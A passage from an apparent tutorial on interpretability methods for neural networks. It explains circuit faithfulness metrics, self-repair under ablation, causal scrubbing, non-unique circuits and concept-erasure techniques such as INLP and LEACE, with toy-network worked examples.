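The largest gap is that the attention patterns are frozen, so a graph shows what moved from one token to another but not why the head attended there. In the "DAG" example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by changing attention. This would be a serious problem for indirect object identification, where the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. A graph for that sentence could show "Mary" reaching the output but omit the step that selects that name.

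Others have since tried the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version for models with downloadable weights. In a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organisations count more than 7,000 graphs made on one public website and say that replications reproduced many of the original findings. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), has a separate section on circuit discovery with replacement models.

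The joint review lists more problems. Error nodes, which have no inputs and so can't be traced further back, are often so common that they block the important routes. The transcoder can also break up a structure that the original model uses. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of addition show features that resemble entries in a lookup table. Finally, each graph covers only one prompt. A graph can show how the model computes 57 + 39, but to learn how the model adds any two numbers, researchers have to find what many graphs have in common.

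## How do we know that a circuit is the right one?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness. A high score is hard to interpret because it depends on how they carried out the ablation, and because several different circuits in the same network can score highly.

### The score depends on the ablation

The two-neuron network for "x1 and x2" shows how far the score can move. Take a circuit that contains only h2, give the network the input (1,1), and fill in h1 from a corrupted input. By Hanna and colleagues' formula, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.68 if the corrupted input is (0,0), 0.27 if it is (0,1) and 1.57 if it is (1,0). In the last case, the circuit does better than the whole network. The value of h1 is higher for (1,0) than for (1,1), so the "ablation" pushes the score up:

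faithfulness = (0.422 + 0.518) / (0.080 + 0.518) = 1.57

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same sensitivity in published circuits. They list six choices behind any such test: how finely to divide the network; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what value to insert; at which token positions to insert it; whether to destroy the ordinary signal or restore it; and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

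Miller and colleagues' main case is Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which had scored 87 percent. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating heads, which leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those the circuit omits. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 percent. This result is awkward because this version of the test best matches the original hypothesis. Inserting resampled values instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating without regard to token position. Averaging over a larger set of reference sentences raised them.

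The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. Scores for single sentences vary a great deal, and a few are in the tens of thousands of percent, possibly because the ratio becomes very large when the full model's own logit difference is near zero. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but differs from it on many individual sentences.

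A faithfulness score far above 100 percent often means that the circuit lacks components that work against the answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 (348 percent) for one kind of garden-path sentence, a sentence that leads readers to misinterpret it at first. According to the paper, the search probably missed many features with negative effects.

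Miller and colleagues also explain why Conmy and colleagues' search recovered the circuits of compiled transformers with zero ablation but not with resampling. One of these transformers computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves that information, so the circuit works without the edge, but zero ablation destroys it. The search results had been compared with a list of the edges that the circuits need under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead used a list of the edges needed under resampling, all three search methods they tried recovered the circuits perfectly.

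A circuit is correct only relative to a choice of ablation, which partly determines what the circuit has to explain. For example, a circuit for indirect object identification only has to pick the right name under mean ablation, but under zero ablation it must also include whatever makes the model predict a name next.

### Networks compensate for missing parts

Ablation is easiest to interpret if the rest of the network behaves as before. This condition fails for the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that it also fails in a larger, 7-billion-parameter model. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect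 is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with values from other prompts and let all later layers recompute.

Ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it, so the total effect should normally be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally push the preferred answer's logit down, pushed it down less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, where the pattern was most regular, compensation explained 92 percent of the variance in the changes after ablation.

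This model had trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation for backup components that Wang and colleagues suspected.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied self-repair in single heads across several families of models, using ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

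Part of this repair comes from layer normalisation rather than from any backup. In this step, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size before producing its output. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this step accounts for 30 percent of self-repair. The amplification also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where the head contributed most, zero ablation caused it every time and resampling caused it 91 percent of the time.

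Individual neurons account for some of the remaining repair. In the language model Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron made up for 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But in a smaller model, the repairing neurons differed from prompt to prompt, so a researcher could not simply add a fixed list of backups to the circuit.

"Backup" may also be the wrong description. On more varied text, some of GPT-2's backup name movers copy names without any ablation. They also start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the regular name movers read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that it is done. They also note that the heads that detect repeated sequences don't seem to have replacements, which is evidence against this as a general account.

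Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic that circuit analysis can tolerate self-repair. The analysis only requires deciding whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components matter so much more than the others that their effects stand out even when self-repair greatly reduces them. Conclusions are less reliable for borderline components and for narrow tasks on which repair can be nearly complete, such as indirect object identification.

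### What noising and denoising can detect

We can reproduce the problem in the toy network by changing 1.8 to 0.5 in the score, which makes the network compute "x1 or x2". On the input (1,1), the score is 1.380. If we replace h1 with its value for (0,0), the score is 0.782, and if we replace h2 instead, it is 0.098. The answer is "true" both times, so testing one neuron at a time suggests that neither matters.

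In the reverse test, researchers run the network on (0,0), where the answer is "false", and copy in one neuron's value from (1,1). Either neuron is enough to make the answer "true", so this test gives the opposite impression from the first. The first test is called noising, because it puts corrupted values into an ordinary run, and the second is called denoising, because it puts ordinary values into a corrupted run.

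*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to whole circuits. It considers a component (the receiver) that takes input from several others (the senders), and distinguishes three ways the senders can combine. In the table, a sender is 1 if intact and 0 if ablated, and the other columns give the receiver's effect on the output.

| Sender 1 | Sender 2 | AND | OR | ADDER |
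|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts with every sender intact (the top row) and ablates one, which changes the result for AND and ADDER but not for OR. Denoising starts with every sender ablated (the bottom row) and restores one, which changes the result for OR and ADDER but not for AND.

Most circuit searches use noising. A search that removes edges one at a time, such as ACDC, will remove one sender of an OR gate and then keep the other because the output now depends on it, so the order of testing determines which edge remains. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each edge separately in the intact network and, according to Chen and colleagues, misses OR gates altogether.

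The smallest faithful circuit contains all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate, so testing for faithfulness doesn't reveal the missing OR edges. To find a circuit whose removal disables the behaviour, a researcher needs all the OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate.

Chen and colleagues therefore run every search with both noising and denoising. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. They checked these labels on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by removing edges. Removing one edge from an OR gate had little effect, removing a second edge from an AND gate added little to the damage from the first, and removing more edges from an ADDER gate increased the damage. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected if the heads are backups for each other, while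 AND gates joined heads with different functions.

Circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as those from noising alone, and removing them harmed the behaviour more. They also varied less between repeated searches. At 5,000 edges, two circuits that Edge Pruning found from different random starting points differed by an average of about 510 fewer edges when the search used both directions.

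The labels still depend on what we measure. In the original toy network, with 1.8 in the score, noising either neuron from (0,0) changes the answer for (1,1) to "false", while denoising either neuron alone leaves the answer unchanged. The network is therefore an AND gate if we measure its answer, but an ADDER if we measure its score, because each neuron adds the same amount in both tests. The scheme also has no label for an exclusive-or gate, where the receiver responds if exactly one sender is active. Both tests would detect a change in such a gate, so we would mislabel it as an ADDER.

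### Causes that ablation misses

Philosophers have long known of this difficulty, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their work to neural networks. On the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis made precise in 1973, event B depends causally on event A if B would not have happened without A. Ablation tests this directly. The theory has trouble with overdetermination. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, then neither throw counts as a cause by this test. In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed.

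Backup heads are a case of preemption. Mueller concedes that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so ablating any one of them makes a measurable difference. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues later found are possible examples, but preemption with full compensation produces the same truth table. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to check whether ablating one component changes what the other does.

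Mueller's second problem is that dependence is not transitive in a chain of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. The hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger. Similarly, a path through a circuit diagram does not guarantee that the component at its start makes any difference to the output.

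A search that keeps only components that affect the final output avoids drawing such paths, but it can leave parts of the circuit unexplained. One published circuit describes how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1 to 3. A feature in layer 3 promotes the next number, but the circuit shows no connections leading into it. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer. The search found features for particular numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the next, and for increasing sequences in the one after that. It also found a feature for citations, which may reflect the test data more than how the model counts. Including every such local cause would soon make a circuit too large to read, so Mueller recommends keeping some of them and using more varied data to filter out the incidental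 ones.

### Scoring components together

Testing every combination of components would reveal all the redundancy, but there are far too many combinations to test. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) uses a shortcut from the philosophical literature. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would otherwise have broken. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it, her throw makes a difference. Similarly, the method patches one component of a network while pinning some later components, called witnesses, to the values they had in the unaltered run, so that they cannot compensate. Nobody knows in advance which components to pin, so the method averages over many random choices.

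In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, ordinary patching measures an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups, which would make the backups look like the main mechanism. With witnesses, the order reverses, to 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

Averaging over random choices is too slow for large models, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also built a search that learns which sets to try. It gives each head an adjustable score, draws sets of heads according to these scores, patches all the heads in a set together, and raises the scores of heads whose sets do the most damage. The sets start large and shrink during training. Pinning witnesses is optional. The table compares this search with older methods on five tasks in each of three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B). Each figure is an average over circuits of different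 sizes, weighted toward small ones, and the maximum is 1.

| Method | Behaviour the circuit preserves alone | Behaviour lost when the circuit is removed | That loss minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sets, settings tuned for each task | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Learned sets, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
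| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The learned sets clearly beat the gradient estimates, but with one setting per model, they are barely better than patching heads one at a time and ranking them by how much they help the behaviour. The tuned figures are also somewhat inflated, because each comes from the setting that scored best on that task and measure. Pinning all the later heads lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, and improved only the third on Qwen3.

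So far, the name movers are a clear example of a mechanism that single patches obscure and witnesses recover, but the averages don't suggest that redundancy distorts most rankings this badly. The more dependable gain is speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

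More than one circuit may fit, even without redundancy. The toy network for "x1 and x2" has six edges, so it has 64 possible circuits. With mean ablation, three of them give the correct output for all four inputs: the full network, the network without the edge from x2 to h1, and the four-edge circuit in which x1 goes only to h1 and x2 only to h2. The usual advice is to prefer the smallest circuit, but here that would select the four-edge one, which the interchange intervention refuted.

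Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found no case with a unique explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many incompatible circuits remained in that study even after the researchers selected for both faithfulness and small size, and the method also found explanations in random networks.

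*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found "active" brain regions because their standard analysis ran thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that interpretability has similar false positives and also a deeper problem, which is that two explanations can fit all the evidence equally well. More data and better statistics can remove errors due to chance, but they can't show which of those explanations is right.

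The paper's smallest example is a network that copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. There are four possible circuits: A, B, both or neither. If we set everything outside the circuit to 0, the first three reproduce the output perfectly. If we prefer smaller circuits, A and B still tie, and no general rule can choose between them because they are interchangeable.

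Further experiments can distinguish between the candidate circuits. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit with only B would output 0. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A, so only the circuit with both matches both results. Each experiment is an interchange intervention with X = 1 as the source.

The example also shows that measuring a component's effect does not establish that the mechanism resides there, although researchers often draw that conclusion. Once they have specified the network, the inputs and the intervention, the effect that passes through a component has exactly one value, so it is identifiable in the statistical sense. The mechanism's location is not identifiable from this measurement, because another component may be able to produce the same behaviour. Circuits in general have the same problem. They become identifiable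 only if researchers test enough interventions to distinguish between the candidates, and in a large network nobody knows beforehand which interventions would do that.

### Causal scrubbing

One way to ask more questions is causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at the research organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022. It tests a hypothesis by making every replacement that ought to be harmless if the hypothesis is true:

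1. Write the hypothesis as a small graph, and state which part of the network computes each of its nodes.
2. Choose an input and start at the output. For each part of the network that the hypothesis says matters there, pick at random another input for which the corresponding node has the same value.
3. Do the same for whatever feeds that part, with a fresh choice for every path, back to the start of the network. Wherever the hypothesis says that something doesn't matter, use a random input.
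4. Compute the output from this mixture of inputs, and compare the average performance over many such runs with the original network's.

Now apply this to the four-edge circuit. It implies that h1 carries only x1 and h2 only x2. For the input (1,1), we may therefore take h1 from any input with x1 = 1 and h2 from any input with x2 = 1:

| | h2 from (0,1) | h2 from (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| h1 from (1,0) | 0.080 | 0.422 |
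| h1 from (1,1) | −0.262 | 0.080 |

One of the four combinations gives "false", so the hypothesis fails. The other three inputs give the right answer in every combination. Mean ablation didn't reveal this failure because it fixed both omitted edges at their averages, where their contributions cancel. Scrubbing draws their values independently, so the contributions don't always cancel. The rotated coordinates from the first section pass without error because each equals x1 or x2 exactly, so a permitted replacement changes nothing.

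A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters everywhere always passes scrubbing, because it allows no replacements. Scrubbing also compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Testing path by path can take too much computation, since the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues left such tests out of their experiments because they are often infeasible.

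### Tests against chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual expectations of a circuit into formal statistical tests: that it preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour is localised in it, and that it contains nothing unnecessary. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. The synthetic circuits, which people had built into a model by hand, came close to the ideal, while the circuits discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The tests can therefore identify a real circuit, and the mixed results for trained models are more likely to reflect the circuits than a fault in the tests.

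*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a more general check, which is to run the same method on copies of the network with random weights. If n of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

Twenty copies are enough to get below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The paper tried this on probes for the sentiment of film reviews in BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none were statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised versions of the model. To test a circuit this way, we could use faithfulness as the score. The test can show that a search has found something specific to the trained network. We can't use it to choose between A and B in the example above, because both are real parts of the same network.

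### What a non-unique circuit is good for

Some researchers reply that they don't need the one true circuit, only one that lets them predict and control what the model does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees. It treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering a chosen set of questions, and recommends reporting all the candidates when several do equally well. Researchers can still believe that a network implements one particular algorithm, but they need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

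The practical reply works for the questions that someone has tested. The toy network's four-edge circuit predicts every answer on ordinary inputs but still gets a swap wrong. In the network with components A and B, the circuit consisting of A alone predicts the output perfectly, but disabling A would leave the behaviour intact because B can also produce it. Someone who wanted to switch the behaviour off would need to disable both.

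Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar gap in real models. One of the methods they compared, Matryoshka Attribution, learns circuits by patching everything outside them, which is also how researchers measure faithfulness. Its lowest faithfulness score on any task was 0.42, better than any other method's lowest. But on at least one task, removing its circuits hurt the model's performance on other tasks slightly more, on average, than on the task they were supposed to explain.

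## How does iterative null-space projection remove a property from a representation?

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) aims to remove one property from a network's activations, such as a word's association with men or women, and leave the other information alone. Ablating a component, by contrast, removes everything it carries. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced INLP, which trains a linear probe to predict the property, removes the direction the probe uses from the activations, and repeats until new probes can no longer predict it.

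### Deleting the direction a probe reads

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. For two neurons, we can draw the activations as a point h = (h1, h2) on a plane and the weights as an arrow w = (w1, w2). The total is w·h = w1·h1 + w2·h2. Moving the point along the arrow changes the total, but moving it at right angles doesn't. The line through the origin along the arrow is the probe's row space, named after the rows of its weight matrix, which has only one row here. The line through the origin at right angles to the arrow is the probe's null space, where the total is zero.

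Orthogonal projection onto the null space slides every point parallel to the arrow until it reaches that second line. Every input then has a total of zero, so the probe gives the same answer for all of them. If w has length 1, the projection matrix is

P = I − wwᵀ, so that Ph = h − (w·h)w

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. In a layer with 768 activations, the null space of such a probe has 767 dimensions, so the projection flattens only one.

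In the toy network for "x1 and x2", with all four inputs equally common, the best linear probe for x1 points along (0.940, 0.342), and w·h is simply x1. Projecting onto its null space leaves

h1 = −0.342·x2

h2 = 0.940·x2

score = 0.598·x2 − 1.8

The score is now at most −1.202, so the answer is always "false". This changes the answer for one of the four inputs, (1,1). Inputs that differ only in x1 now have identical activations, so the projection has removed x1 completely, and it has left x2 intact.

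The projected activations for (1,1) are the ones the network normally computes for (0,1), so deleting x1 here has the same effect as setting it to 0. The choice of 0 is arbitrary, as it is in zero ablation. Setting x1 to its average of 0.5 instead would give (1,1) a score of −0.561, which is also "false".

### The algorithm and its proofs

Real activations often encode a property along many directions, so a new probe can usually recover it after one projection. INLP takes a set of activation vectors, each with a label for the property, and proceeds as follows:

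1. Set P to the identity matrix.
2. Train a linear classifier W to predict the labels from the projected vectors.
3. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space of W, put them in the columns of a matrix B, and compute the projection BBᵀ.
4. Replace P by BBᵀP, and project the vectors again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a newly trained classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. Then return P.

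Ravfogel and colleagues' pseudocode uses a fixed number of rounds instead of the test in step 5, so the user has to check that the classifiers have failed.

For a property with two values, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that successive classifiers are orthogonal (at right angles to each other). Suppose the second classifier starts with all weights at zero and learns by gradient descent on a convex loss, where every local minimum is a global minimum. Each training step adds a multiple of some input vector to the weights. After the first projection, all the input vectors lie in the null space of the first classifier. Any sum of their multiples also lies there, so the second classifier's weights stay orthogonal to the first's.

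It follows that the product of the projections is itself a projection. If w1 and w2 have length 1 and are orthogonal, then

(I − w2w2ᵀ)(I − w1w1ᵀ) = I − w1w1ᵀ − w2w2ᵀ

The product of the two projections sends every vector to the intersection of the two null spaces. The order of the projections makes no difference, and applying the product a second time changes nothing. Each round removes one dimension, so n rounds leave at least r − n of the original r. Rounding errors build up in long products, so in practice Ravfogel and colleagues add the row-space projections and compute the null space of the sum. This also gives a valid projection when the classifiers aren't exactly orthogonal.

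Projection also limits how much the geometry of the space changes. Removing the direction w changes the distance between two vectors by at most the difference in their components along w, so two words that are equally "male" along w stay exactly as far apart as before. The deleted direction may still have carried other useful information.

### Gender in word vectors and biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed INLP as a general way to remove information, but tested it mainly on bias and fairness problems. In their first experiment, they used GloVe vectors, which represent each word by a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. They labelled words as male or female by their position along the direction from "she" to "he". A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100 percent accuracy before INLP and 49.3 percent after 35 rounds. A small neural network could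 still separate them with 85.0 percent accuracy.

Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP lowered the linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4 percent, while removing ten directions taken from pairs such as "woman" and "man" lowered it only to 80.7 percent. INLP also raised the vectors' correlation with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489 on a standard test. But professions that had been close to "male" words mostly stayed close to them.

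The second use was to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicts a person's profession from a short biography. With BERT vectors, the gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly fell from 0.184 to 0.095 after 300 rounds of projection. Accuracy also fell, from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

Removing a property can reduce accuracy much more when the property is closely tied to the task. Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of tweets, then removed information about whether each tweet was in African American or Standard American English. When both dialects were equally common in happy and sad tweets, accuracy fell from 76 to 75 percent. When 80 percent of the happy tweets and 20 percent of the sad ones were in African American English, accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent.

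### Linear guardedness

We can reproduce this side effect in the toy network by correlating its inputs, so that (0,0) and (1,1) each make up 40 percent of the data and (0,1) and (1,0) each make up 10 percent. In the rotated coordinates from the first section, y1 equals x1 and y2 equals x2. When we use INLP to remove x1, the first round deletes y1. But y2 still predicts x1 with 80 percent accuracy because the inputs are correlated, so the second round deletes y2 too, which leaves nothing of the representation.

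A less destructive edit exists, but finding it requires defining the goal exactly. Ravfogel and colleagues call a set of vectors linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict the property from them better than guessing the most common label. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) base the definition on loss instead of accuracy. Under their definition, the vectors X linearly guard the label Z if, for every non-negative convex loss, no linear predictor b + Wx has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.

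They prove that this is equivalent to two conditions that are easy to check. The vectors in each class must have the same average, or, equivalently, every activation must have zero covariance with the label:

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i

Cov(X, Z) = 0

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that replacing every vector with the average of its class cannot increase a linear predictor's expected loss if the loss is convex. So if all the classes have the same average, the predictor can do no better than a constant. For the other direction, if the averages differ, a predictor trained with the usual classification loss can improve on a constant by giving a little weight to the difference.

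An edit Px + b therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when P maps the covariance between X and Z to zero. For a property with two values, that covariance points along the difference between the two class averages, so deleting that one direction is enough. INLP often needs more than one round because it deletes the direction its classifier uses, which can differ from the direction between the class averages. In the correlated toy data, the classifier uses (1, 0) in rotated coordinates, but the averages differ by (1, 0.6).

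### Mean projection, RLACE and LEACE

Mean projection removes each vector's component along the direction between the two class averages. Belrose and colleagues show that one such projection is enough to give linear guardedness.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes RLACE as a game between a linear classifier and an eraser. The classifier is trained to recover the property, while the eraser is trained to find the edit that makes the classifier perform as badly as possible.

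LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, computes the smallest sufficient edit directly. It needs no iterative training, because it has a formula:

r(x) = x − A⁺QA(x − E[X])

LEACE first subtracts the average from each vector. The matrix A then rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, Q projects them orthogonally onto the directions that covary with the label after the rescaling, and A⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector. This edit has the smallest mean squared change of all edits of the form Px + b that achieve linear guardedness.

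Ravfogel and colleagues argued that an orthogonal projection does the least harm because it moves each vector to the nearest point of the null space. This is true once the null space is fixed, but linear guardedness only requires removing a particular direction, and the vectors can end up in a different subspace. LEACE's projection is therefore not restricted to the null space and is usually oblique, meaning that it moves points onto the subspace at an angle other than 90 degrees.

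On the correlated toy data, LEACE sets y1 to 0.5 and replaces y2 by y2 − 0.6·(y1 − 0.5). The mean squared change is 0.34, compared with 0.38 for an orthogonal projection through the average point that deletes the same direction. Only the second coordinate still varies:

| x1 | x2 | Share of data | Second coordinate after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | −0.3 |
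| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.7 |

The coordinate's average is 0.5 whether x1 is 0 or 1, so logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, would learn a weight of zero. Checking whether the coordinate is above 0.5 still recovers x2 for every input, so LEACE has kept the information that INLP destroyed.

The same check predicts x1 correctly for 80 percent of the data. The result satisfies Belrose and colleagues' definition of linear guardedness but not Ravfogel and colleagues', because accuracy is not a convex loss. A trained linear classifier can perform at chance even when a more accurate linear rule exists.

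How much LEACE damages other properties also depends on the measure. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure interference as the proportion by which erasing one property reduces a probe's ability to predict another. In the toy data, a least-squares probe for x2 explains all of its variance before the edit and 64 percent afterwards, so the interference is 0.36. Yet a simple threshold still recovers x2 perfectly after the edit.

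### What a linear guarantee leaves out

The table also shows that a non-linear probe can recover a property that is linearly guarded. All four values are different, so a probe that can memorise them recovers x1 exactly. Later layers of a network are also non-linear, so they may still be able to use a property that is linearly guarded in an earlier layer.

A second gap is that the property may still be recoverable within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a classifier can still recover gender among the nurses even when the dataset as a whole is guarded for gender. In their classification experiments, they therefore trained each round's classifier on one randomly chosen class, such as a single profession. The toy data have the same problem. Among inputs with x2 = 1, the coordinate is 1.3 when x1 is 0 and 0.7 when x1 is 1, so a threshold between those values recovers x1 perfectly.

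He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this conditional leakage and prove that it is often unavoidable. The covariance between an activation and a property is the average covariance within the groups plus the covariance that comes from differences between the groups. For the coordinate in the table and x1, with x2 defining the groups, this gives

0 = −0.096 + 0.096

If x1 is correlated with x2 and the two groups still have different averages, the second term can't be zero. The first term then has to cancel it, so x1 must remain linearly detectable within at least one group. An eraser can remove the property overall or within each group, but it can't do both and still keep the linear information about the groups.

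He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. They measured how well a classifier could detect the tube by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random image with a tube a higher score than a random image without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

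After LEACE, an attacker could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis, scoring 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the edit. Two other checks had suggested that nothing leaked. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and on new images the best attacker without access to the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 obtainable from the diagnosis alone. LEACE also lowered a linear classifier's score for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731.

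He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that removes the property's covariance within each group but allows whatever the group itself reveals about the property. Its leakage within diagnoses was about the same, at 0.767, but it kept the diagnosis score at 0.865. Another method subtracts the average difference associated with the property from every vector. Within diagnoses, a non-linear attacker could detect the tube more easily after this edit than in the unedited vectors.

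The guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. In He and colleagues' experiments on photographs of faces, linear probes again scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data but between 0.538 and 0.554 on photographs of new people. Non-linear probes scored between 0.863 and 0.903 on the new photographs, so the guarantee's restriction to linear probes mattered far more than the change of data.

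### Non-linear erasers

Three methods from 2026 are designed to remove the property for non-linear readers as well. One of them, Obliviator, from Akbari and colleagues, extends the condition used in LEACE, which makes each activation's covariance with the label zero. Obliviator is meant to do the same for every function in a very large family of smooth functions of the activations. If all those covariances are zero, the activations and the label are statistically independent, and no reader can recover the property.

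No formula achieves this, so Obliviator works in rounds. In each round, it first trains an encoder, a small network that rewrites the vectors, to reduce their dependence on the unwanted property while keeping their dependence on the original vectors and, if available, on task labels. It then selects functions of the encoder's output that preserve the wanted information without covarying with the unwanted property, and passes them to the next round. Akbari and colleagues found that the best earlier erasers left non-linear probes 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, whereas Obliviator could reduce them to chance.

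*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector into a code and reconstructs the vector from that code. The decoder receives the property's value alongside the code, so the code doesn't need to contain that value. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for dependence between the code and the property.

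Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the property, the code keeps all the other information in the vector. The proof assumes that this other information is itself independent of the property, which is false for correlated pairs such as gender and profession. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find this ideal solution. In a simulation where they gradually broke the independence assumption, small violations did little harm.

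Their main test used the biographies and BERT vectors again. When gender accuracy was down to about 56 percent, roughly chance, profession accuracy was still about 74 percent with the autoencoder's codes. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was about 56 percent, or 61 percent when it could use the profession labels during erasure. On vectors from a Llama model, the autoencoder's profession accuracy was about 81 percent, against 66 to 74 percent for Obliviator, but gender accuracy was still around 63 percent.

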